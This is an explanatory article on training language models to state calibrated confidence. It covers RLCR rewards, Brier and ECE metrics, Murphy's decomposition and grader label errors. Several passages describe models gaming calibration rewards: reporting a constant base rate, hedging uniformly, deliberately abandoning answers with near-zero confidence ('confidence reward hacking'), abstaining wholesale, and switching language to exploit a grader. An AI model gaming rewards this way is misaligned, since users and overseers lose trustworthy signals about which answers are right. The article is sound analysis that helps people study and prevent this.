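# Uninformative confidence as a way to satisfy calibration rewards

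## Confidence training and scores that say nothing

Confidence training teaches a language model to state the probability that each of its answers is right. The model writes "Canberra", for example, then "95%", and the training reward depends on both. The 95% is the model's stated confidence, though some systems use words such as "likely" instead of a number. Developers want a figure that people and programs can act on, and training often brings the figure close to the model's real accuracy on average. But a model can achieve this with a number that hardly varies between its right answers and its wrong ones. Such confidence is uninformative, yet a model that gives it can still get a good part of the reward and a perfect score on the most common test of calibration.

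### Why models state confidence, and why ordinary training spoils it

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence tracks its correctness, so low confidence warns of a likely error, while the other model's errors look just like its right answers. With a warning, a user can check the answer, and a program can stop, ask a person or send the question to a stronger model. Engineers can also get a kind of confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but users and most downstream software see only the text, so the written number is the one that matters to them. Few developers publish figures on its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude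 Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

Training or testing confidence requires knowing which answers were right, so a grader gives each answer a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of grader. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, a program checked whether the answer matched the reference string exactly. For mathematics, another program checked whether two expressions were equivalent. For several of the test sets, a second language model read the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replied yes or no. All three kinds of grader can err. Damani and colleagues kept only the mathematics problems that had numerical answers, because grading errors on the others could make training unstable.

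The standard way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with a reward based only on whether the answer is correct. A right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The reward ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't penalize overconfidence. It also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess gets the same 0 as "I don't know" and some guesses are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks, many of which grade in this binary way and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

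In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on correctness only and tracked its confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error from overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the reward on whole responses, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The reward does not favour keeping alternatives open, so the model also concentrates its probability on similar questions where its response is wrong.

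Large commercial models show the pattern too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all of its confidence scores fell between 90 and 100, so they were little help in deciding which answers to check.

### One training step under RLCR

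Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) as a remedy. It keeps the reward for correctness and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the model's stated confidence and the correctness label. This is meant to keep the model as accurate as before while making its confidence match its chance of being right. A training step on a single question runs as follows, though in practice each step covers many questions.

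1. The training program draws a question and puts it to the model.
2. The model generates several responses, known as rollouts. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 per question. Each rollout contains some reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1.
3. The grader gives each answer its label $z$, which is 1 or 0.
4. The program computes a reward for each rollout, $R = z - (c - z)^2$.
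5. A method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares the rollouts with one another by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues left out the division, which they thought might help the model learn from extreme cases of miscalibration.
6. The program adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts above the group mean become more likely and rollouts below it less likely.

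Suppose a group has four rollouts. Two are right, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, and two are wrong, with the same two confidences. The group's mean reward is 0.15.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | +0.84 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | +0.36 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 | −0.24 |

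A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence receives nine times the penalty of one given with 0.3. But the reward applies to the whole response, so training still makes the 0.3 answer less likely, even though its confidence was appropriately low. Its probability just falls less than that of the 0.9 answer.

Which confidence pays best depends on how often the answer is right. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

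$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The second term vanishes when $c = p$, so the best report is the true probability. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR creates these two incentives, but their proof takes $p$ as given. If a model cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, then as far as it can judge, $p$ is the same for every question, and its best report is a constant.

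### What the scores measure

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of confidence that are easy to confuse. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In symbols, $\Pr(z = 1 \mid c) = c$ for every confidence level $c$ that the model uses. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

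Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and in each bin compares average confidence with the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Zero is the best value. The result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

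The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

This is the same quantity that RLCR subtracts, so a model's average RLCR reward is its accuracy minus its Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. For a loss $S$, where lower is better, this means

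$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,[S(p,z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,[S(c,z)] \quad\text{for every } c.$$

Many natural-looking penalties fail that condition, including the absolute difference $|c - z|$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, so a model trained with this penalty would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

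AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is what random numbers would give. AUROC ignores the size of the numbers. A model could halve all its confidences and keep the same AUROC.

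A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but the model settled only 10.3% of the problems. ECE was 0.513, which is very poor. Still, the model more often than not gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to settle, so the ranking had some value.

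### A model that always reports 60%

In the opposite case, which is the one that matters for confidence training, confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, so the base rate (the share of right answers over the whole set) is 60%. The model reports 60% confidence for every answer. All the answers land in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so ECE is zero. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

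Here is that model beside two others with the same accuracy. One reports 100% confidence in every answer. The other reports 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% confidence in the remaining 40, of which 6 are right.

| Confidence reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
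| 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 | 0.495 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score can separate the last two models because it depends on discrimination as well as calibration, but a single Brier score does not show how much each contributes. A constant report can still raise the reward substantially. A model that reported 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would earn 0.60. Switching from "always 100%" to "always 60%" gains 0.16 of the possible 0.40 improvement, and the model has to learn only one number.

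Reporting the base rate $b$ on every question gives a Brier score of $b(1-b)$, a useful baseline for published results. In the geometric analysis study, reporting 10.3% on every problem would have scored 0.092, while the model scored 0.351. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55.3% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.367, also worse than the constant's 0.247. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and scored 0.103, better than the constant's 0.182, so its confidence did carry information about individual answers.

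RLCR's main result is good by this standard, though less dramatic than the headline. After ordinary correctness training on a version of HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, with a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always reported 100% confidence would get the same scores. With RLCR, accuracy was about the same at 62.1%, ECE fell to 0.03, the Brier score fell to 0.21 and AUROC rose to 0.69. Always reporting 62.1% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, so a model could have achieved more than four fifths of the Brier improvement without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC is better evidence that RLCR taught this model something about individual answers. On six kinds of questions outside the training set, AUROC was still 0.68, but ECE was much worse at 0.21.

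Other runs have gone worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and saw ECE fall while AUROC failed to rise. A model can satisfy a calibration reward without useful confidence in at least four ways:

- In base-rate reporting, the model gives its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer, a case that *CALIBER* (2026) singles out as a reason not to trust ECE on its own.
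- In uniform hedging, the model lowers its confidence on all answers alike, which reduces ECE if it was overconfident, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports for correction methods that turned confidence down across all questions.
- With abandoned answers, the model gives up on a question it might have got right and attaches near-zero confidence to a wrong answer, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call confidence reward hacking. This pays only if the reward is hackable, meaning that a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence can earn more than an honest attempt. RLCR's reward is not hackable, because a wrong answer earns at most 0 while an honest attempt earns $p^2$ on average.
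- In blanket abstention, a model that earns nothing for declining and loses points for errors learns to decline almost everything, including, in experiments by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, questions it could still solve.

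## Why a calibrated score can be useless for decisions

Weather forecasters had to separate calibration from discrimination in the Brier score before language models existed. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the score into three terms. One of them, resolution, is zero for a model that reports the same confidence for every prediction.

### Splitting the Brier score

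Sort the answers into groups so that every answer in group $k$ has the same stated confidence $c_k$. The group holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, and a share $a_k$ of them are right. The base rate is $b$. Within one group, split the gap between confidence and label at the group's accuracy:

$$c_k - z = (c_k - a_k) + (a_k - z).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2(c_k - a_k)(a_k - z)$. The cross term averages to zero over the group, because the labels average $a_k$. Since every label is 0 or 1, the average of $(a_k - z)^2$ is $a_k(1-a_k)$. Adding up the groups, each weighted by its size, gives

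$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k).$$

The second sum is the variance of the labels inside the groups. Over the whole set the labels have variance $b(1-b)$, and this total consists of the variance inside the groups plus the variance between them:

$$b(1-b) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - b)^2.$$

Solving this for the inside part and substituting it above gives Murphy's formula:

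$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", but the reliability term measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the base rate. Higher resolution is better, so the term has a minus sign. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. If a model always reports the same confidence, all its answers fall into one group whose accuracy is the base rate, so its resolution is zero whatever confidence it reports.

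Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, interprets the terms as differences between Brier scores. The reliability term is how much the Brier score falls when each stated confidence is replaced with the actual accuracy of its group. These corrected confidences score at least as well as reporting the base rate every time, and the difference is the resolution term. Resolution therefore measures how much the model's confidence would improve on the base rate after correction.

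If a model gives every answer a slightly different confidence, such as 0.601 and 0.602, each answer forms its own group. Every group is then entirely right or entirely wrong, so resolution reaches its maximum even if the confidences are meaningless. Evaluators avoid this by putting nearby confidences into bins, though the three terms then no longer add up exactly. In Siegert's example, with 27 yearly temperature forecasts in five bins, the discrepancy was only 0.00007. According to *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, small samples also cause the standard method to overestimate the reliability term, which makes forecasts look worse calibrated than they are, and the method can err in either direction on resolution.

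A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best expected score. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every such rule divides in the same way into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, with only the measure of distance changing from rule to rule.

Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues similarly advise forecasters to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is how far the forecasts spread towards 0 and 1, regardless of the outcomes. Calibration is required because a model could be very sharp by reporting 1% and 99% at random. If a model is calibrated, $c_k$ equals $a_k$, so the variance of its confidence equals its resolution. A calibrated model whose confidence hardly varies therefore has almost no resolution. Bröcker proved a version of the rule. Of all the forecasts that someone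 could derive from a given forecast, the one that corrects each number to the true frequency has the best expected score.

### An example with easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gets 90 of the 100 easy ones right and 30 of the 100 hard ones, so its base rate of correct answers is 60%. One version of the model reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer. An informed version gives the same answers but reports 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones.

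Both versions are perfectly calibrated. The informed one has resolution because each of its groups lies 0.3 away from the base rate:

$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.6)^2 + \tfrac12(0.3-0.6)^2 = 0.09.$$

Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both, so the informed version has a Brier score of 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The informed version ranks 90 × 70 = 6,300 of these correctly, because the right answer is easy and the wrong one hard. It ranks 30 × 10 = 300 pairs the wrong way round. The other 3,000 are ties and count half, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.8125.

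| | Always 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8125 |

### What the difference is worth to a user

Suppose a user earns 1 point for using a right answer, loses 4 for using a wrong one, and gets nothing for withholding an answer. Using an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ on average, so the user should use answers with confidence above 0.8.

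If every answer has a confidence of 0.6, the user withholds all 200 and earns nothing. With the informed reports, the user keeps the 100 easy answers, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. The user then earns 90 − 40 = 50 points, or 0.25 per question across all 200.

The size of the gain depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the user should use answers with confidence above $k/(1+k)$:

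| Cost of a wrong answer | Use answers above | Points per question, always 0.6 | Points per question, 0.9 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The informed reports never do worse, because a user could always ignore the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. They don't help when the loss from an error is so small that the user accepts even the hard answers, or so large that the user rejects even the easy ones. They help most when the loss is 1.5, where a user who knows only the base rate expects to do equally well by using the answers or withholding them.

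Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that such a user's regret equals calibration error, measured with the scoring rule that the user's payoffs imply. Regret here is the extra amount the user could have earned by choosing, with hindsight, the best response to each confidence level instead of taking the number at face value. In the long run, a forecasting method is therefore calibrated exactly when no user with bounded payoffs has any regret.

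When a wrong answer loses 4 points, a user who sees 0.6 everywhere has no regret about rejecting every answer. The only other response to that number is to use them all, which would lose an average of one point per question. Foster and Hart call the most that anyone could earn from a set of reports its decision value. Calibration ensures that the user gets all of this value, but the value depends on how the reports sort the answers. It is 0 for the constant report and 0.25 for the informed one.

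### What a correct base rate is good for

The constant report of 0.6 still has some value. If the model always reported 100% instead, a user who believed it would use all 200 answers, gaining 120 points for the right ones and losing 320 for the wrong ones. A user who sees 0.6 can tell that the model is not accurate enough for the job and avoid that loss.

A base rate helps with other decisions about a whole model. A buyer can choose a model that is right 75% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time. A manager who expects 1,000 answers from the second model can budget for about 400 corrections, but can't use the base rate to identify which answers need them. These decisions require only one number per model, which a developer can publish after a single test on labelled questions, so training the model to repeat the number after every answer doesn't improve them.

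The constant is also calibrated only for the mix of questions it came from. If the share of easy questions falls from a half to a fifth, accuracy in the example drops to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the report of 0.6 is much too high. Reports of 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones stay calibrated after this change, as long as the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

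An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test even when the base rate keeps changing, as Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration*. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, called Nature, who chooses a sequence of rainy and dry days. Each day the forecaster states a chance of rain and then sees whether it rained.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule with no randomness can lose this game badly, because Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can bring the forecasts and the actual frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, for any sequence of weather. The forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather beyond a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

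Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof of a slightly weaker version. The forecaster may forecast only 0, $1/k$, $2/k$ and so on up to 1, and the forecaster's loss is the reliability term of the Brier score.

1. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy, including any randomness in it, before play begins.
2. The forecaster then works out the chance of rain each day from the announced strategy and rounds it to the nearest multiple of $1/k$. Over enough days, the frequency of rain behind each forecast comes close to the forecast, and the expected loss is at most $1/k$.
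3. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to two-player games in which one side's loss is the other's gain and both have finitely many strategies. By this theorem, a player who can randomise can guarantee the same result without hearing the opponent's strategy first.
4. So there is a randomised way of forecasting that keeps the expected loss at or below $1/k$ against every sequence.

This theorem applies to long sequences with feedback after every forecast. A language model taking a fixed test gets no feedback between questions, so the theorem does not describe it directly. Such a model can be calibrated more simply, by stating the base rate as its confidence on every question. The theorem still matters because it shows that good calibration is no evidence of knowledge, even on a sequence that an opponent chose to be difficult. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

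Stricter tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. An examiner could check calibration separately on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and so on, but Foster and Vohra describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a single method can pass every check on any given countable list. They also describe a broader result by Sandroni. If a test ends after a finite time and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster has a randomised strategy that will probably pass it too.

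The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with one another. Foster and Vohra consider proper scoring rules a good method for comparing two forecasters, but not for certifying a single forecaster against an unknown reality. They cite a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that can identify which of two experts is informed, provided that one is. For a language model, the obvious comparison is with a forecaster that always gives the base rate, and resolution measures how much the model could improve on it.

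### Fixing the numbers without losing the knowledge

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate a forecast into sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a number. Calibration depends on whether the labels are right, so a calibration score can't identify expertise, which lies in grouping days that turn out alike. They measure expertise by the variance of outcomes within the bins, which they call refinement. It is the second sum in the first formula for the Brier score above. Lower refinement means better sorting and, because refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution, higher resolution.

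Their main result is that a forecaster can correct the stated probabilities while preserving how the forecasts group events. Whenever the original forecast is, for example, 85%, the new forecast is the share of past 85% forecasts that came true. They prove that the new Brier score exceeds the old refinement by at most $m(\ln t + 1)/t$, where $m$ is the number of different forecasts and $t$ the number of days. With ten confidence levels and 10,000 labelled answers, this bound is about 0.01. With only 1,000 answers it is about 0.08, which in the worst case would cancel most of the informed model's advantage in the example. They call the method "calibeating" because the new forecast beats the old one by about the old one's calibration error.

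No such relabelling helps a constant report. There is only one bin, and the best label for it is the base rate.

Which of two informative forecasts is better can depend on the user. *Proper Calibeating* gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasts where one has better refinement under the Brier score but not under another proper scoring rule. Bröcker had expected this whenever neither forecast contains all the information in the other. This condition never holds when one of the forecasts is the constant report, because anyone with informative confidence can ignore that information and report the base rate.

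### Good ranking with the wrong numbers

A score can also fail in the opposite way, by separating right answers from wrong ones perfectly but giving them the wrong probabilities. Foster and Hart describe a forecaster in a place where rainy and dry days alternate, who gives a 75% chance of rain before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. A model that similarly scored every right answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25 would have an AUROC of 1. But a user who accepts only answers scored above 0.8 would reject all of them, including the half scored 0.75, which are always right.

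The same can happen with the easy and hard questions. Here are two distorted versions of the informed reports, with the same answers and the same cost of 4 for an error:

| Reports on easy and hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.8125 | 0.3025 | −1 |
| 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.8125 | 0.2625 | 0 |

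With the overconfident version, the user accepts everything and ends up worse off than with the constant 0.6, while with the underconfident version the user accepts nothing. Both versions have a worse Brier score than the constant, even though they contain information it lacks. A Brier score above the base-rate level therefore doesn't prove that a model's confidence is uninformative, so evaluators also have to check resolution or AUROC.

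A developer with some labelled answers can easily correct miscalibrated confidence values, but no correction of the values alone can supply missing information about which answers are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the values themselves. They have a point if users apply fixed thresholds and nobody corrects the confidences first.

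In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, to judge its own solutions to mathematics problems. AUROC rose from 0.408 to 0.637, but ECE worsened from 0.101 to 0.297. Temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks all the confidences by one factor without changing their order, then reduced ECE to 0.079.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to turn raw confidence scores into probabilities that an answer is right. One set of scores came from asking Gemma-2-9B whether its own answers to science questions were true. For these scores, ECE fell from 0.381 to 0.026, but AUROC was 0.482 before and 0.481 after, slightly worse than chance both times. The researchers also prove that if a score carries little information about correctness, its AUROC must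 be close to 0.5.

### The risk-coverage curve

The payoff example used one threshold, but different users want different ones. A risk-coverage curve shows the results for all of them. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve for a system that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and passes the other questions to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0 raises coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the curve.

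In the example, the informed version can answer half the questions with a risk of 10%, or all of them with a risk of 40%. The constant version can only answer all of them at 40% or none at all. Perfect calibration guarantees that a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate at or below 20%, and the constant version satisfies this guarantee because it answers no questions at that threshold. This is one reason Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which questions to answer.

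The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. Rank the $N$ answers from most to least confident, and let $R_i$ be the error rate among the first $i$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

and lower is better. An error near the top of the ranking enters almost every $R_i$, while one at the bottom enters only the last few, so AURC punishes confident errors most. In a large set, an error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of about 0.69, and one that outranks 95% of the answers has a weight of about 3. Luo and colleagues also train models on a reward derived from AURC.

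The formula assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. With ties, the result depends on how the evaluator orders the tied answers, and a constant report ties all of them. If the order is random, the expected AURC is 0.40 for the constant version, the same as its error rate, and about 0.19 for the informed version. Perfect ranking of the same answers would give about 0.09 rather than zero, because the 80 wrong answers are still included as coverage approaches 100%.

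AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A model that was right 85% of the time and gave every answer the same confidence would have an expected AURC of 0.15. That is better than the informed version's 0.19, even though the model's confidence would be useless for choosing between answers.

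## How errors in correctness labels lower confidence

The calculations so far assume that the correctness labels are true. Real graders mark some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A model trained on a grader's labels learns to state the chance that the grader will accept an answer. For an answer that is probably right, that chance is usually lower than the chance that the answer is right.

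### The best report under a faulty grader

Suppose a grader rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones, whatever the question. (From here on $b$ stands for this error rate, and $\bar p$ for the base rate.) An answer with probability $p$ of being right can get a label of 1 in two ways: it is right and the grader accepts it, or it is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. The chance of a 1 is therefore

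$$q = (1-a)p + b(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

RLCR's expected reward becomes $q^2 - (c-q)^2$, the earlier formula with $q$ in place of $p$, so reporting $c = q$ maximizes it. Every strictly proper scoring rule has the same optimum, because the label is the only outcome used in the score.

The best report falls below $p$ when $ap > b(1-p)$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, every confidence above zero falls. If the two error rates are equal, confidences above 50% fall and those below 50% rise. The best report always lies between $b$ and $1-a$, so a grader that rejects a fifth of right answers caps confidence at 80%, even for answers the model is sure of.

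Resolution shrinks too. The labelled accuracy of each group is $b + (1-a-b)p_k$, and the labelled base rate is $b + (1-a-b)\bar p$, so the distance between them is $1-a-b$ times the true distance. Squaring gives

$$\text{resolution against the grader's labels} = (1-a-b)^2 \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar p)^2.$$

If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, the best reports for the model that is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones become 0.72 and 0.24. Easy questions still rank above hard ones, so AUROC on the true labels is still 0.8125. But a user who loses 4 points for a wrong answer, and so needs confidence above 0.8, no longer accepts any of the model's answers.

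| Reports on easy and hard questions | ECE, grader's labels | ECE, true labels | Brier, grader's labels | Brier, true labels | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
| 0.72 and 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Always 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0 |

A developer who trains and tests with the same grader will not notice the problem. By the grader's labels, the accurate reports look overconfident and the lowered ones look perfect. The labels also weaken the incentive to discriminate. With true labels, a model that learns to tell easy questions from hard ones gains 0.09 over one that states the base rate. With these labels it gains 0.0576.

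GRPO does not remove the effect. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that subtracting the group's mean reward cancels $b$ when training compares right answers with wrong ones, leaving a signal scaled by $1-a-b$. But the subtraction doesn't change which reported confidence gets the highest reward, which is still $q$. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help much either if the errors depend on the question rather than the individual rollout. In one study in the survey, a grader's mistakes on eight rollouts of the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of that.

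### When errors depend on the question or the wording

If labeling errors are equally common across all questions, they shrink every confidence by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Errors concentrated in particular kinds of question can change the ranking.

Suppose that half of the 100 easy questions have answers with only one natural wording, such as a year, while the other half have answers that people can phrase in many ways. The grader rejects 70% of the right answers in the second half and makes no errors on the first half or on the hard questions. The best reports are now 0.9 for the first half of the easy questions, 0.27 for the second half and 0.3 for the hard questions. The second half are as accurate as the first, but they now rank below the hard ones, and AUROC on the true labels falls from 0.8125 to exactly 0.5. The grader rejects about 26% of right answers overall,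 and if it spread those errors evenly, AUROC would not change. A user with a threshold of 0.8 can still accept the 50 answers at 0.9, but that earns only half as much as before.

Error rates that differ between easy and hard problems don't always harm the ranking. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In the example, those rates would lead to reported confidence of about 0.15 for hard answers and 0.89 for easy ones. The easy answers still rank higher, but the hard ones look half as reliable as they are. A user who loses little from errors could then discard hard answers that are worth using.

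Subject matter can have a similar effect. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, and revised 1,143 of them. On items where they had corrected the question or the reference answer, GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. Some of that change comes from clearer questions rather than better answer keys. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine. A model trained on the original key would have learned to be especially unsure in those subjects, partly because of mistakes in the key.

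If the labeling errors depend on wording, the model can also change its wording. Its confidence and the share of its answers marked correct then both rise, although its knowledge stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that began answering in Chinese because the grader rejected English answers.

### How wrong labels can make a constant look best

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show how grading errors can lead a developer to discard informative confidence. They changed only the correctness labels on a fixed set of answers and confidences.

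Their explanation rests on an identity for the Brier score. Let $Y$ be the true label and $s$ the grader's. Swapping one for the other changes the squared error of a confidence $c$ by

$$(c-s)^2 - (c-Y)^2 = s^2 - Y^2 - 2c(s-Y).$$

The terms $s^2 - Y^2$ are the same for every set of confidences, so they cancel when a developer compares two sets, A and B. If $\Delta$ is A's Brier score minus B's, then over $n$ answers

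$$\Delta_{\text{grader}} - \Delta_{\text{true}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i^{A} - c_i^{B})(s_i - Y_i).$$

An error in a correctness label has no effect on the comparison where A and B give the same confidence. Where they differ, marking a right answer wrong shifts the comparison towards whichever gave it the lower confidence. In one reported case, the model's own confidence in a right answer was 1.00 and the adjusted confidence was 0.72. The grader marked the answer wrong, which contributes $-2 \times (-0.28) \times (-1) = -0.56$ to the sum, in favour of the adjusted version. If a grader's only errors are false rejections, and one set of confidences is lower throughout, these contributions all favour the lower set and never cancel.

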